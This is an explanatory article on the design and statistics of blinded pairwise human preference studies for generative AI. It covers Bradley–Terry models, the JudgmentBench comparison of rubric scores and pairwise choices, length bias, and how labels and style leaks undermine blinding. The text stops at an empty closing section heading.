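# Blinded pairwise human preference studies of generative AI: design, win rates and limits

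## What is a blinded pairwise preference study?

A blinded pairwise preference study compares generative AI systems by showing people two outputs for the same prompt and asking which they prefer, without telling them which system produced which. Researchers use these studies when there is no answer key and quality is a matter of judgment, as with a legal memo or a picture.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave practising lawyers tasks such as revising the indemnification clause in a warrant agreement to favour the client more. In each trial, a lawyer read the task, consulted the reference documents if needed, read two unlabelled answers from an AI model and picked the better one. The instructions did not offer a tie as an option. Lawyers who found two answers equal were told to go with a slight preference, "even if it feels like a coin toss".

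The lawyer here is the rater, and the pick is one judgment. Blinding means hiding from raters which system or person produced each output. A system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and the baseline is the system or human work it is compared against. Some studies accept ties and need a stated rule for counting them in the win rate. Most studies shuffle which output comes first, because position alone can sway a choice.

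### Why people compare and do not score

Raters could instead see one output at a time and score it from, say, 0 to 10. But scoring also involves comparison, with imagined texts that differ from rater to rater. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) points out that a rater who scores a text has to compare it with a hypothetical text at each level of the scale.

Long before AI, food scientists found that tasters used numerical scales inconsistently. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, described how some tasters spread their scores over the whole scale while others used only part of it, and how some gave higher scores on average than others. He quoted two colleagues who called the scale a "rubber yardstick" because a wide gap between two samples shrank when a third, better sample was added.

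In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), human reviewers scored successive fortnightly batches of an AI agent's work. Differences between batches explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. Subtracting a constant for the harsher reviewer could not correct the scores, because that reviewer's marks were 1.40 standard deviations lower on latency (how long the agent paused) but only 0.13 lower on conversation structure.

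One person's scores can also change over time. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers score the same research idea twice on a 0–10 scale, typically about three weeks apart. Test–retest reliability, which would be 1 if everyone repeated their score exactly, was 0.586. A person's score had to change by about 4.4 points to clearly exceed noise. The average over all 63 rose by only 0.44 points, so most of the change differed between individuals and wasn't a shared trend.

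This kind of drift in a rater's standards distorts absolute rates more than differences between groups. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, one annotator labelled 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers "annoying" in a first batch and 10.0% in a second, done on another day. Because the items came in random order, the shift affected every group of papers alike and distorted comparisons between them less than the absolute rates. A pairwise trial applies the same principle to each judgement. The rater sees both outputs in one sitting, so a harsh mood affects both.

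Comparing outputs also seems to be easier than rating them directly. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people judge image captions both ways, and the comparisons were faster and produced more agreement. The study had only eight raters, so it offers limited support.

### From handwriting samples to the Bradley–Terry model

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, showed how to turn choices between pairs into a scale, for things like handwriting samples and children's drawings that no ruler can measure. He started from inconsistency. An observer who meets the same pair twice may choose differently, and Thurstone's explanation was that each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value. The observer picks whichever impression is stronger at that moment. Specimens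 that lie close together will therefore swap places often, and distant ones hardly ever, which makes it possible to work back from the share of choices to the distance:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the observer's impressions of them, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations in those impressions. x₁₂ is the share of choices for specimen 1, converted into standard deviations on a bell curve. An observer in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, which makes r positive and reduces the noise in the difference. Thurstone also described the opposite effect, contrast, in which a fine specimen makes the other look worse.

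In Thurstone's simplest case, the spreads are equal and the correlation is zero, so S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 · x₁₂, measured in units of the common spread. If specimen 1 wins 75% of the time, x₁₂ is 0.674 and the two specimens are 0.95 units apart.

The version in common use today came out of taste testing. Tasters tire quickly, and Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recalled that his interest in the method began there: people judge taste or smell more easily when they face few samples at a time. In 1952 he and Milton Terry published the model that bears their names. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already worked it out for chess in the late 1920s, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Each item i has one positive number, its strength s_i, and

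P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Taking the logarithm of the odds turns this into a plain subtraction:

ln [ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ] = ln s_i − ln s_j

If one system has strength 3 and another has strength 1, the first wins with probability 3/4. Its odds of winning are 3 to 1, and the log-odds are ln 3, or about 1.10. The only mathematical difference from Thurstone's simplest case is that the noise follows a logistic curve instead of a normal one. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar results.

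The Bradley-Terry model adds to the win rate only when there are three or more systems, because with two its strengths are just another way of writing the win rate. If i beats j at odds of 3 to 1 and j beats k at 2 to 1, the model implies that i beats k at 6 to 1. This is how a table of pairwise results can become a ranking. The implied odds can be wrong, but in Bradley's long experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted well. When it did not, one or more of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

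Pooling judges' choices can hide disagreement between them, as in a small example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper. Two tasters compared roast pork from hogs raised on three diets, and each taster judged every pair of diets five times. The pooled totals look similar, with the diets chosen 8, 12 and 10 times out of 20 comparisons each, but the first taster chose diet 1 in only one of ten comparisons and the second chose it in seven of ten.

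### Comparisons against rubrics: JudgmentBench

Few studies have directly tested comparing against scoring with the same experts and the same tasks. Yang and colleagues did so with 51 lawyers and 30 tasks from a private collection belonging to the legal AI company Harvey. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels of quality. Its instructions set six dimensions, including precision, completeness and analytical depth, all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate". For each task, a lawyer received one answer per level and either scored all three with a rubric (an expert-written list of criteria with points for each) or compared all three possible pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task, producing 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

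The researchers then ranked the three levels within each task twice, once by average rubric score and once by Bradley–Terry strength estimated from the comparisons, and correlated each ranking with the intended one. A rank correlation of 1 means the order matches the intended one, −1 means it is reversed, and swapping two neighbouring levels gives 0.5. The average correlation was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. The median time was 1.92 minutes per comparison and 4.73 minutes per rubric score.

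The gap is much smaller for single judgments. Lawyers picked the higher-level answer in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores put it ahead 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. A single judgment that is right about two-thirds of the time is a weak signal, but each pair of levels within a task drew between 11 and 23 judgments, and a majority of 17 independent judgments at that rate would be right more than nine times in ten. The figure of 0.908 describes pooled opinion, not the accuracy of an individual lawyer.

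Scoring may also have done poorly partly because of these rubrics. In about three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons, the higher-ranked and lower-ranked answers earned the same points. Even a coarse rubric still shows where an answer lost points, which a preference alone does not.

Neither method can serve as the standard for judging itself, so the researchers used constructed levels, whose order they fixed before any rater saw the answers. A method that recovers this order is sensitive to whatever the instructions changed, but that may not be quality, because the instructions also changed length. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons.

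In a follow-up by Yang and colleagues, twelve of the lawyers rejudged 300 pairs. The excellent answers were unchanged, but the model had rewritten the weaker ones to be longer. The win rate of the excellent answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length adds L percentage points to the longer answer's win rate, and everything else adds Q to the excellent answer's, then 50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7, so L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0. Under this simple assumption, about two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. That is not all bias, since a longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis, and the rewriting may have changed more than the word count.

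The intended order of the answers may also be wrong for some pairs. When the researchers had another model, GPT-5.4, pick the better of an "excellent" and a "good" answer, it chose the "excellent" one 69 times in 100. A lawyer who preferred the "good" answer may therefore have been right in some cases. Real systems also rarely differ in the same direction on all six dimensions at once. For example, one may be more thorough but less clear than another. JudgmentBench provides decent evidence that comparisons pick up differences these rubrics missed, but it cannot show how large that advantage would be between two ordinary products.

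### Confidence intervals, power and agreement

Three statistical ideas come up whenever researchers report a preference result.

A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate that allows for chance variation in the sample. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. In JudgmentBench, comparisons led rubrics by 12.7 percentage points in single judgments, with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 18.6. The whole interval is well above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the lead. For the average shift of 0.44 points among the researchers in Zhang and colleagues' study, the interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, which is compatible with either no shift or a shift of a full point.

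*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. If the true shift among those researchers were 0.44 points, with the spread observed in the data, a study of 63 people would find a significant difference at the usual 5% threshold only about one time in three. Finding no significant difference in a study with so little power is weak evidence that there is no difference.

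*Inter-rater agreement* is how often raters give the same answer to the same pair. Raw agreement flatters the raters, because two people tossing coins would agree on half of all forced choices. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 70% of pairs and chance agreement is 50%, their kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.4. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) follows a convention that counts values below 0.40 as poor and values of 0.75 or higher as excellent. Versions of kappa calculate chance agreement differently, so a report should name the one it uses.

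To measure agreement, a study has to plan for several raters to judge the same outputs. In JudgmentBench, two lawyers who judged the same task and the same two quality levels favoured the same level 55.3% of the time, but they generally saw different versions of the answers. Only three comparisons had more than one rater for identical outputs, far too few to separate disagreement between lawyers from differences between texts. Even high agreement would not have shown that the preferred answers were better, since raters can agree because they all favour the longer answer.

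### The winner may still be bad

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a 75% win rate for strengths of 3 and 1, and the same for 30 and 10. Because only the ratio matters, the scale has no zero point and no threshold above which an output is acceptable. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two raters can give identical preferences throughout even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. Similarly, a 75% win rate is equally possible between two excellent systems and between two useless ones.

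A preference study cannot show that the winner was good unless it also asks how good each item is. Taste testers therefore add such a question, although it has all the faults of scoring. In *Consumer Perceptions and Acceptability of Traditional Dishes Prepared with Provitamin A-Biofortified Maize* (Govender, Pillay and colleagues, 2019), 120 adults in rural South Africa tasted dishes labelled with random three-digit codes and circled the code of the sample they preferred in each pair. The researchers warned that a taster may dislike both samples and still prefer one, so the panel first rated every dish on a five-point scale of faces, from very bad to very good.

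## How is a small study set up?

Most human evaluations of AI-written text are small. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences held in 2024 and 2025. Among the papers that gave the numbers, the median evaluation had three raters and 170 samples. More than half of the papers reported seven or fewer of 20 details that affect whether another team could repeat the work.

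Those details also determine what a win rate measures. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) defines the quantity being estimated as the probability that a randomly chosen evaluator prefers one model to another under a given protocol, on prompts from a fixed distribution. If researchers change the prompts, the question or the raters, they change the true value as well as the noise in the estimate.

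Three studies of AI-made web pages show how much protocols can differ. *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) ranked ten commercial tools that build a website from a written description. *LandingAgent* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that writes landing pages, which introduce a product to visitors, using profiles of real pages as a guide. *MM-WEBAGENT* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that plans a page and has other AI models make its images and videos. All three studies hid which system made which page and shuffled the order.

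| | Jung and colleagues | Baek and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | ten tools against each other | one system against a baseline | one system against competing methods |
| Raters | 194 hand-picked professionals | 23 participants | 50 annotators with relevant backgrounds |
| Question | which page they would deliver to a client | which is better on each of five criteria | how the pages compare on four aspects |
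| Answers | left or right | either page, or a tie | five levels, from "much worse" to "much better" |
| Judgments | 4,075 | 230 per criterion | not reported |

### The claim

Researchers should first decide what claim the study will test, because the rest of the design depends on it. Li and colleagues introduced their user study as a test of whether people agree with their automatic scoring, but they report a win rate for their own system, which does not measure that agreement. A written hypothesis would expose such a mismatch, but *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) cites a survey in which only 13% of papers on text generation stated one explicitly.

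The claim also determines which answers raters need. *Training-free Diffusion Acceleration with Bottleneck Sampling* (2025) claims that a faster way of generating images and videos preserves their quality. Its five trained annotators could answer "Same", and usually did. Without that option, they would have had to guess, and an even split produced by guessing would have looked the same as one in which each method had strong supporters.

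### Sampling the prompts

Drawing prompts at random from a known source protects against choosing ones that suit one system. *Generative UI* (2026) used 100 prompts drawn at random from LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between chatbots, and disclosed that eight had been excluded. Jung and colleagues instead had GPT-5 write 30 client briefs of 150–180 words, and published them all. A language model that writes many prompts without feedback often produces near-copies, which test less than the same number of varied prompts. *WorldJen* (2026), a video benchmark, avoided this risk by using prompts from real people.

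Filtering prompts can bias a sample even when the original pool was fair. Li and colleagues generated prompts for their benchmark, rendered a page for each and discarded those whose pages had implausible layouts or inconsistent styles. This removes broken prompts but may also remove hard ones. If the pipeline that rendered the pages resembled the system under test, the filter would favour that system.

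Sometimes the two systems give identical outputs for part of the sample. *CAST* (2026) describes a method for choosing the best of four generated videos. The researchers sampled 300 prompts, but their method and its rival chose different videos for only 158, so raters compared only those. Suppose the method had won 60% of those comparisons. Over all 300 prompts, raters would have preferred its video in about 95 cases and the rival's in 63, and the videos would have been the same in 142. Reporting only the 60% would exaggerate the practical difference.

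### One output or the best of several

Generative systems usually produce a different output each time, even for the same prompt, so researchers must decide how many outputs to request and which to show. The strictest rule is to show the first. In *Event-Driven Video Generation* (2026), researchers fixed the random seed (the number that determines the system's random choices) and used the first video for each prompt.

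Rankings can change when each model gets several tries and only its best output counts. In *LabInstruct* (2026), a benchmark of instructional videos for laboratory work, MiniMax H3 led when each model made one video per task. The researchers then took the best of three videos on 40 of the tasks. MiniMax H3's score rose only from 55.3 to 57.8, while Seedance 2.0 gained 14.0 points and Wan 3.0 gained 11.1, and both overtook it. These are benchmark scores, not win rates, but selecting the best videos would also change what raters see in a preference study.

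A study can reasonably compare either each system's first output or its best of several. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) generated 16 responses per prompt from every model and compared the models on their best ones. This approximates what a patient user could get, while the first output is closer to what a hurried user gets. The comparison becomes unfair when one system's outputs go through a selection that the other's do not.

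Jung and colleagues gave each tool up to two attempts per prompt, with up to two repairs per attempt if the page would not display, and kept the first usable page. This hides unreliability, because a tool that often failed on its first attempt could look as good as one that never failed. Baek and colleagues generated three pages per product for each setting, but their main text does not state which of these pages raters saw in the single-page comparisons.

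### Equal tools and settings

A system can win because it had better tools or spent more. MM-WebAgent could use specialised models to generate images and videos, while the code-only systems it competed with mostly used placeholders. It cost an average of $3.21 per page, compared with $0.14 and $0.27 for two competing agents. Li and colleagues tested whether the tools alone explained the advantage. Giving the same tools to GPT-5.1 without the planning system raised its automatic score only from 0.42 to 0.45, while the full system reached 0.75. That supports the view that planning contributed to the advantage, but the raters' win rate alone doesn't separate the effect of planning from that of the tools or the extra spending.

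LandingAgent used about 428,000 tokens (word fragments) per page, and Baek and colleagues did not match token use across methods. Their result supports the claim that the complete system makes better pages than the baseline, but does not show that it would still do so if both used the same number of tokens.

Input limits cause subtler problems. One of the ten tools in the study by Jung and colleagues, Figma Make, accepted only 500 characters, so the researchers shortened its briefs. It came second, with a win rate of 57.1%. The shorter briefs may have kept it from first place by omitting details, or helped it by leaving more freedom, and there is no way to tell which from the votes.

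A poorly configured baseline can also create an apparent win. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined a study of min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next word. Human raters had scored its output against that of top-p, an older method. In one condition, top-p was set to 0.1, which lowered its scores. The original researchers pooled this condition with the others in their first analysis, then changed the setting to 0.9 in a later experiment.

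### Raters and the pairs they see

Researchers should set eligibility rules before recruiting, since the result describes the people who voted. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), evaluators had to be certified psychiatrists with at least two years of practice since certification and a current caseload. The researchers excluded anyone who had helped develop the system or had published on AI in psychiatry within 24 months, to reduce the influence of expectations.

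Researchers also need to decide which rater sees which pairs. The simplest plan is a crossed design, in which every rater judges every pair. For *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), 20 participants judged the same 600 pairs of app screens, giving 12,000 judgments. Because everyone saw the same pairs, differences between their answers reflect the raters rather than the pairs they received.

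Jung and colleagues asked each expert for 60 votes, the first 30 of which would cover every prompt once. Participation was voluntary, and the 194 experts cast 4,075 votes, an average of only 21 each. Different experts therefore judged different parts of the material.

The researchers also chose pairs with an algorithm that, among other things, favoured evenly matched tools. A strong tool then meets strong opponents more often, which lowers its raw win rate. To adjust for this, they ranked the tools with TrueSkill, a rating method that accounts for the opponent's strength and is related to the Bradley–Terry model. Win rates and ratings can rank tools differently. Base44 won 47.4% of its comparisons and Same.new won 45.8%, but Same.new had a slightly higher rating.

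### The exact question

Jung and colleagues asked designers, "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" They worried that if they asked which page people liked more, the answers would reflect personal taste. Their question ties the judgment to professional practice, but it may also lead designers to choose a safe page over a more original one.

A question can also combine two criteria that conflict. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026) asked raters to choose the image that better satisfied the prompt "while preserving overall visual quality". If one image follows the prompt more closely and the other looks better, each rater has to decide how much each criterion counts. The win rate then depends on how different raters weigh the criteria as well as on differences between the images.

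Separate questions avoid this. *Open-Form Geometric Style Transfer* (2026), a study of systems that redraw sketches in a given style, asked participants one question each on style, structure and overall preference. But answers given together can influence one another. Gehrmann and colleagues describe evidence that collecting criteria in separate tasks makes the answers less correlated, though this costs more. Participants in the LandingAgent study judged four of the five criteria on single pages. A page that looked attractive may also have seemed more readable, so LandingAgent's wins on five criteria are not five independent pieces of evidence.

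Readers need the exact wording of a study's questions to judge its results, because even small changes can suggest an answer. For example, asking how much more fluent text A is than text B implies that A is more fluent. In an earlier survey that Gehrmann and colleagues cite, 65% of 478 quality questions did not appear in the papers that used them.

### Forced choice, ties or a strength scale

In a forced choice, raters must pick a winner every time, which makes them look for small differences. Raters who have no preference must guess, and their guesses pull the win rate towards 50%. A tie option lets them record that they have no preference, but cautious raters may use it to avoid a hard decision.

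Some researchers split the tie option into two answers. In *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026), 60 trained experts could answer "both good" or "both bad", which captures some of the information about absolute quality that a plain preference omits. The CAST researchers offered "Cannot judge" as well as "Tie", so raters who could not assess a pair did not have to call it equal.

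Asking raters how strongly they prefer one output lets researchers distinguish narrow wins from clear ones, if they keep that distinction in the analysis. Li and colleagues collected answers on a five-level scale and then reduced them to win, tie or lose, so a system that won every comparison narrowly would get the same win rate as one that won every comparison clearly.

A study can also show two outputs side by side and ask raters to score each one separately. In *From Scores to Samples* (2026), 42 participants scored pairs of videos from 1 to 5 on 20 prompts. The difference between the two scores gives a preference, and the scores themselves show whether raters thought either video was good. Raters may use the scale differently, a problem that pairwise choices avoid, but some of that difference cancels out when the same person scores both videos.

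### Attention checks and exclusions

Raters who click at random pull a forced-choice result towards 50%. In *Event-Driven Video Generation*, 10% of the assignments were attention checks, which were pairs with an obvious answer, for instance because one video did not match the prompt. The researchers also repeated some comparisons with the two sides swapped. The correct answer to an attention check should not depend on which system the rater prefers, because otherwise researchers exclude people for disagreeing with them.

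Exclusion rules can lead to the same mistake. If researchers drop raters who often disagree with the majority, both agreement and the winner's lead will tend to rise, even if those raters were careful and had different tastes. It is safest to fix the rule in advance and report how many people it removed. *From Scores to Samples* reports keeping all 42 complete submissions. Only 6% of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed mentioned any filtering of the data, so readers can't tell whether the others kept everything.

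Schaeffer and colleagues found that the min-p paper had left out a third of its participants' scores without mentioning them. These were all the scores for one baseline, basic sampling, which participants had rated along with two other methods. Schaeffer and colleagues could find the omission because the original researchers had published their data, and the original researchers later added the scores to their results table.

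### Preregistration

To preregister a study, researchers post a dated plan before they collect data. For a preference study, the plan should state the main question, the number of prompts and raters, the exclusion rules, how ties will be handled and the main analysis. Without a plan, readers can't tell whether the researchers chose the analysis after seeing which one favoured their system.

That choice affected the conclusions drawn from the min-p data. The original researchers pooled all conditions into one test and concluded that min-p scored consistently higher. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate tests in the conditions they considered fair. Five were significant at the usual 5% threshold, but only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Min-p may still have an average advantage in the pooled data, but the claim that it scored consistently higher needs support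 from the separate conditions.

Researchers may depart from a plan if they explain how. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a preregistered writing experiment and lists two choices the researchers made afterwards. They picked one of several registered diversity measures as the main one, and they relied on blinded human ratings instead of AI scores because the AI scorers favoured AI-written text. They also labelled unregistered analyses as exploratory.

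### What the three web-page reports let a reader check

Jung and colleagues give the most detail about their procedure. Readers can inspect all the prompts, including the shortened ones, as well as the wording of the question and the rule for choosing pairs. The win rates in the results table average 50%, as they should if the tools appeared about equally often, because every vote produces one win and one loss. The 8,150 "unique tool comparisons" in the report are the 4,075 votes counted twice, once for each tool. The researchers had not yet released the rated websites.

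In a study by Baek and colleagues, 23 people each judged ten comparisons on five criteria, giving 230 responses per criterion. Participants preferred LandingAgent in 56–65% of responses, depending on the criterion, and the baseline in 21–30%. The rest were ties. The researchers used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a preference and can account for similarities among one person's answers. They also corrected for testing five criteria. The preference for LandingAgent was statistically significant on all five, with odds ratios from 2.07 to 4.05.

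The main text does not explain how the regression handled ties, but it probably dropped them. At the extremes of the reported shares, LandingAgent won about 1.9 to 3.1 times as often as it lost. If ties counted as losses, the ratio would be only 1.3 to 1.9. The reported odds ratios fit better with the analysis that excludes ties, since this kind of model often gives somewhat larger ratios than the raw counts. The main text also does not state who the participants were or how the researchers chose the ten comparisons. The choice of comparisons matters a great deal because adding participants would not have added pages.

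Li and colleagues report a single winning rate of 78.99%, calculated as wins divided by all comparisons, so ties did not count as wins. They do not report how many prompts or judgments it is based on. The 95% interval would extend about 7 points either way for 94 wins in 119 independent judgments, but less than 1 point for 7,899 wins in 10,000. The rate also pools all the opponents and all four aspects. The methods in the researchers' automatic evaluation ranged from weak to fairly strong, so the rate depends on how often raters saw each one, and readers cannot tell whether MM-WebAgent beat the strongest.

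### An invented example

Suppose researchers compare two systems, A and B. Each system answers the same 40 prompts once. Each of ten raters compares the two answers to every prompt once and chooses A, B or a tie, which gives 400 judgments. A wins 208, B wins 112 and 80 are ties.

The 320 judgments that name a winner are the decisive judgments. A was on the left in half of them and on the right in the other half:

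| Position of A | A wins | B wins | Decisive judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Right | 88 | 72 | 160 |
| Total | 208 | 112 | 320 |

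## What does hiding the source achieve, and does the hiding hold?

Knowing the source of a text can bias raters. Someone who pays for one chatbot may read its answers more generously than a rival's, and someone who dislikes AI-written fiction may look harder for faults in a story labelled as AI-written. Blinding is meant to prevent this bias, so that the win rate depends only on the outputs. Researchers measure how much bias blinding removes by showing people the same texts under different labels.

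### Same texts, different labels

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) paired human-written texts with AI versions for three tasks: rephrasing Wikipedia introductions, summarising news articles and arguing for a position. Paid online workers picked the better text in each pair. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels ("Human Generated" and "AI Generated") and some saw those labels swapped. The workers made 16,200 judgments, 1,800 for each combination of task and labelling condition.

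*Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used the same three conditions with literary prose. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. The researchers took 30 of these in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each from a short instruction. Each of 556 people judged five pairs, choosing the passage that better matched the named style.

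The table gives the win rate of the AI text in each condition.

| | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Persuasion (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |
| Literary styles (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |

The AI text was slightly ahead in all four rows without labels and behind with correct labels, although the 47.8% in the last row is too close to 50% to rule out chance.

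Zhu and colleagues summarise their result as a preference of "over 30%" for the human label, which is easy to misread. In the rephrasing task, the human text's win rate rose from 48.8% without labels to 64.8% with correct ones, an increase of 16 percentage points, or about a third of the unlabelled rate. The difference exceeds 30 points only between the two labelled conditions, where the same human text won 64.8% of the time as "Human Generated" and 31.6% as "AI Generated".

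If a correct label lowers the AI text's win rate by L points and a swapped label raises it by the same amount, then L is half the difference between the two labelled win rates, and their average is the win rate without the label's effect. For rephrasing, L is 16.6 and the average is 51.8%, compared with 51.2% in the unlabelled condition. For the literary passages, L is 6.9 and the average is 54.7%, compared with 55.3%. The close match suggests that blinding removes the label's effect.

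However, one of the literary labels named Queneau and his translator while the other named GPT-4, so some of the effect may be respect for a famous author. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment using only AI models as judges, with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and found the same pattern. In the main experiment, the models were more sensitive to labels than people were, with a gap between swapped and correct labels of 34.3 points for the models and 13.7 for people. A study that uses AI judges therefore also needs to hide the source.

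### Labels on single texts

Label effects have also appeared when people see one text at a time. In a field experiment, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025, *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*) showed people answers to popular questions, each written by a person or by AI, and told half the participants who or what had written them. Participants tended to prefer the AI answers overall, but disclosure significantly reduced that preference.

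The largest body of evidence comes from Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, who ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. They kept the writing the same and changed only what readers believed about its author. Disclosing AI involvement lowered evaluations by an average of 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. The first version of this work, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), reported no meaningful effect of disclosure, so an effect of this size can be easy to miss in a few experiments.

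A modest effect on ratings can still matter a lot in a pairwise study, because two good outputs are often close in quality. In the simplest case of Thurstone's model, a label that improves raters' impression of one of two equally good texts by a quarter of a standard deviation raises that text's win rate from 50% to 57%.

Asking raters to ignore the source does not seem to be enough. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes 16 experiments. In one, some of 3,590 participants were asked to judge a text as art and others to judge qualities such as coherence and logic. Both groups rated it lower when they believed AI had written it. In other experiments, participants first read about AI's impressive abilities, or the software was given a name and gender or presented as a human writer's tool. None of these changes reliably removed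 the penalty.

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University varied both the text and the label in *Bot or not*, a study of short stories. In the preprint, 1,498 adults each read one story by a person or by ChatGPT. The researchers told half that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had. The version published in 2026 had 1,682 readers in this experiment, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, while labeling a story as human raised ratings by about 3%. AI stories presented as human work got the highest ratings, according to a statement from the publisher quoted in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

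The experiment had no blinded condition, since every reader was given an author, true or false, though Il Foglio called the readers "unwitting". It also used only six stories, so the AI lead may partly reflect which ones the researchers chose. That choice matters less for the label effect, because it compares readers who were told different things about the same kinds of story.

All of these experiments compared AI authorship with human authorship. A comparison between two AI systems instead involves opinions about companies and products, which could have a larger or smaller effect.

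### How the source leaks

A model's writing habits can identify it even when its name is removed. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare unlabelled work by AI models and human experts. They removed model names from filenames but deliberately left style and content unchanged, and they acknowledge that graders may have recognised some of the models. OpenAI's outputs often contained em dashes, Claude's frequently used the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

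A recurring defect can also make a system recognisable. Before the researchers improved the prompt, more than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. A grader who saw these squares several times could recognise the system without learning its name. Expectations could then affect the ratings again, because a system that did well on the first ten prompts may get the benefit of the doubt on the eleventh. In the invented example, each rater compares A and B forty times, which gives them plenty of time to learn the recurring features of each system's output.

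*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) set aside word choice and sentence structure and found that narrative choices still distinguish AI fiction from human fiction. AI stories over-explained their themes and tended to have tidy, single-track plots. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* reports that models also had their own habits, such as ChatGPT's frequent dream sequences and Gemini's frequent character descriptions. Changing the vocabulary and deleting the dashes would not remove these patterns. But they were found by analysing more than 50,000 AI stories, and a reader with a single pair may not notice them.

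People are often poor at spotting AI text. Raters in the study by Zhu and colleagues identified the human text correctly about 50% of the time for rephrasing and persuasion, and 57% for summaries. In *Bot or not*, 905 other participants read both kinds of story and did no better than chance, with 39% correct in one experiment and 52% in the other. If these were two-way guesses, 39% is below chance, which would mean that readers shared a mistaken idea of what AI writing looks like. People did better in *A moral Turing test* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of written justifications for moral and other choices, where their accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75%.

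It is unclear whether experience helps people identify the source. In *Bot or not*, people who reported more expertise with AI guessed better, while those who reported expertise in fiction did not. *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (2025) found no significant benefit from expertise with AI or frequent use of it. Its participants attributed both the human and the AI documents to AI too often, even though the AI documents were noticeably longer. Many of the signs people rely on are also weak. Lancaster University's *Text editions*, which describes a dataset on how people judge authorship, notes that polish, repetition and formulaic structure may seem revealing but also occur in human writing.

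These results are somewhat reassuring for studies that compare AI with people. They are weaker evidence on whether a regular user of two chatbots can tell them apart, because that is a different task.

### How much damage a leak can do

A rater does not have to be right about the source to be influenced by it. If a guess sways raters as much as a printed label, a correct guess moves the win rate by L points in one direction and a wrong guess moves it by L in the other. With a share p of correct guesses, the net shift is

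pL − (1 − p)L = L(2p − 1)

At p = 0.5 the two effects cancel, although the guesses still add noise to individual judgments. At p = 0.75, half of the full label effect remains.

For the summaries in the study by Zhu and colleagues, L is 18.7 points and p is 0.569, so the formula predicts that guessing lowered the AI text's unlabelled win rate by about 2.6 points. The actual unlabelled win rate, 55.0%, was 2.9 points below the average of the two labelled conditions. Each of these percentages has a margin of error of about two points, so the close match may be partly luck. The formula also overstates the effect of guessing if a private guess is less persuasive than a printed label, which is likely. Even so, the formula shows that imperfect blinding can remove most of a label's effect.

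### Repairing the blinding

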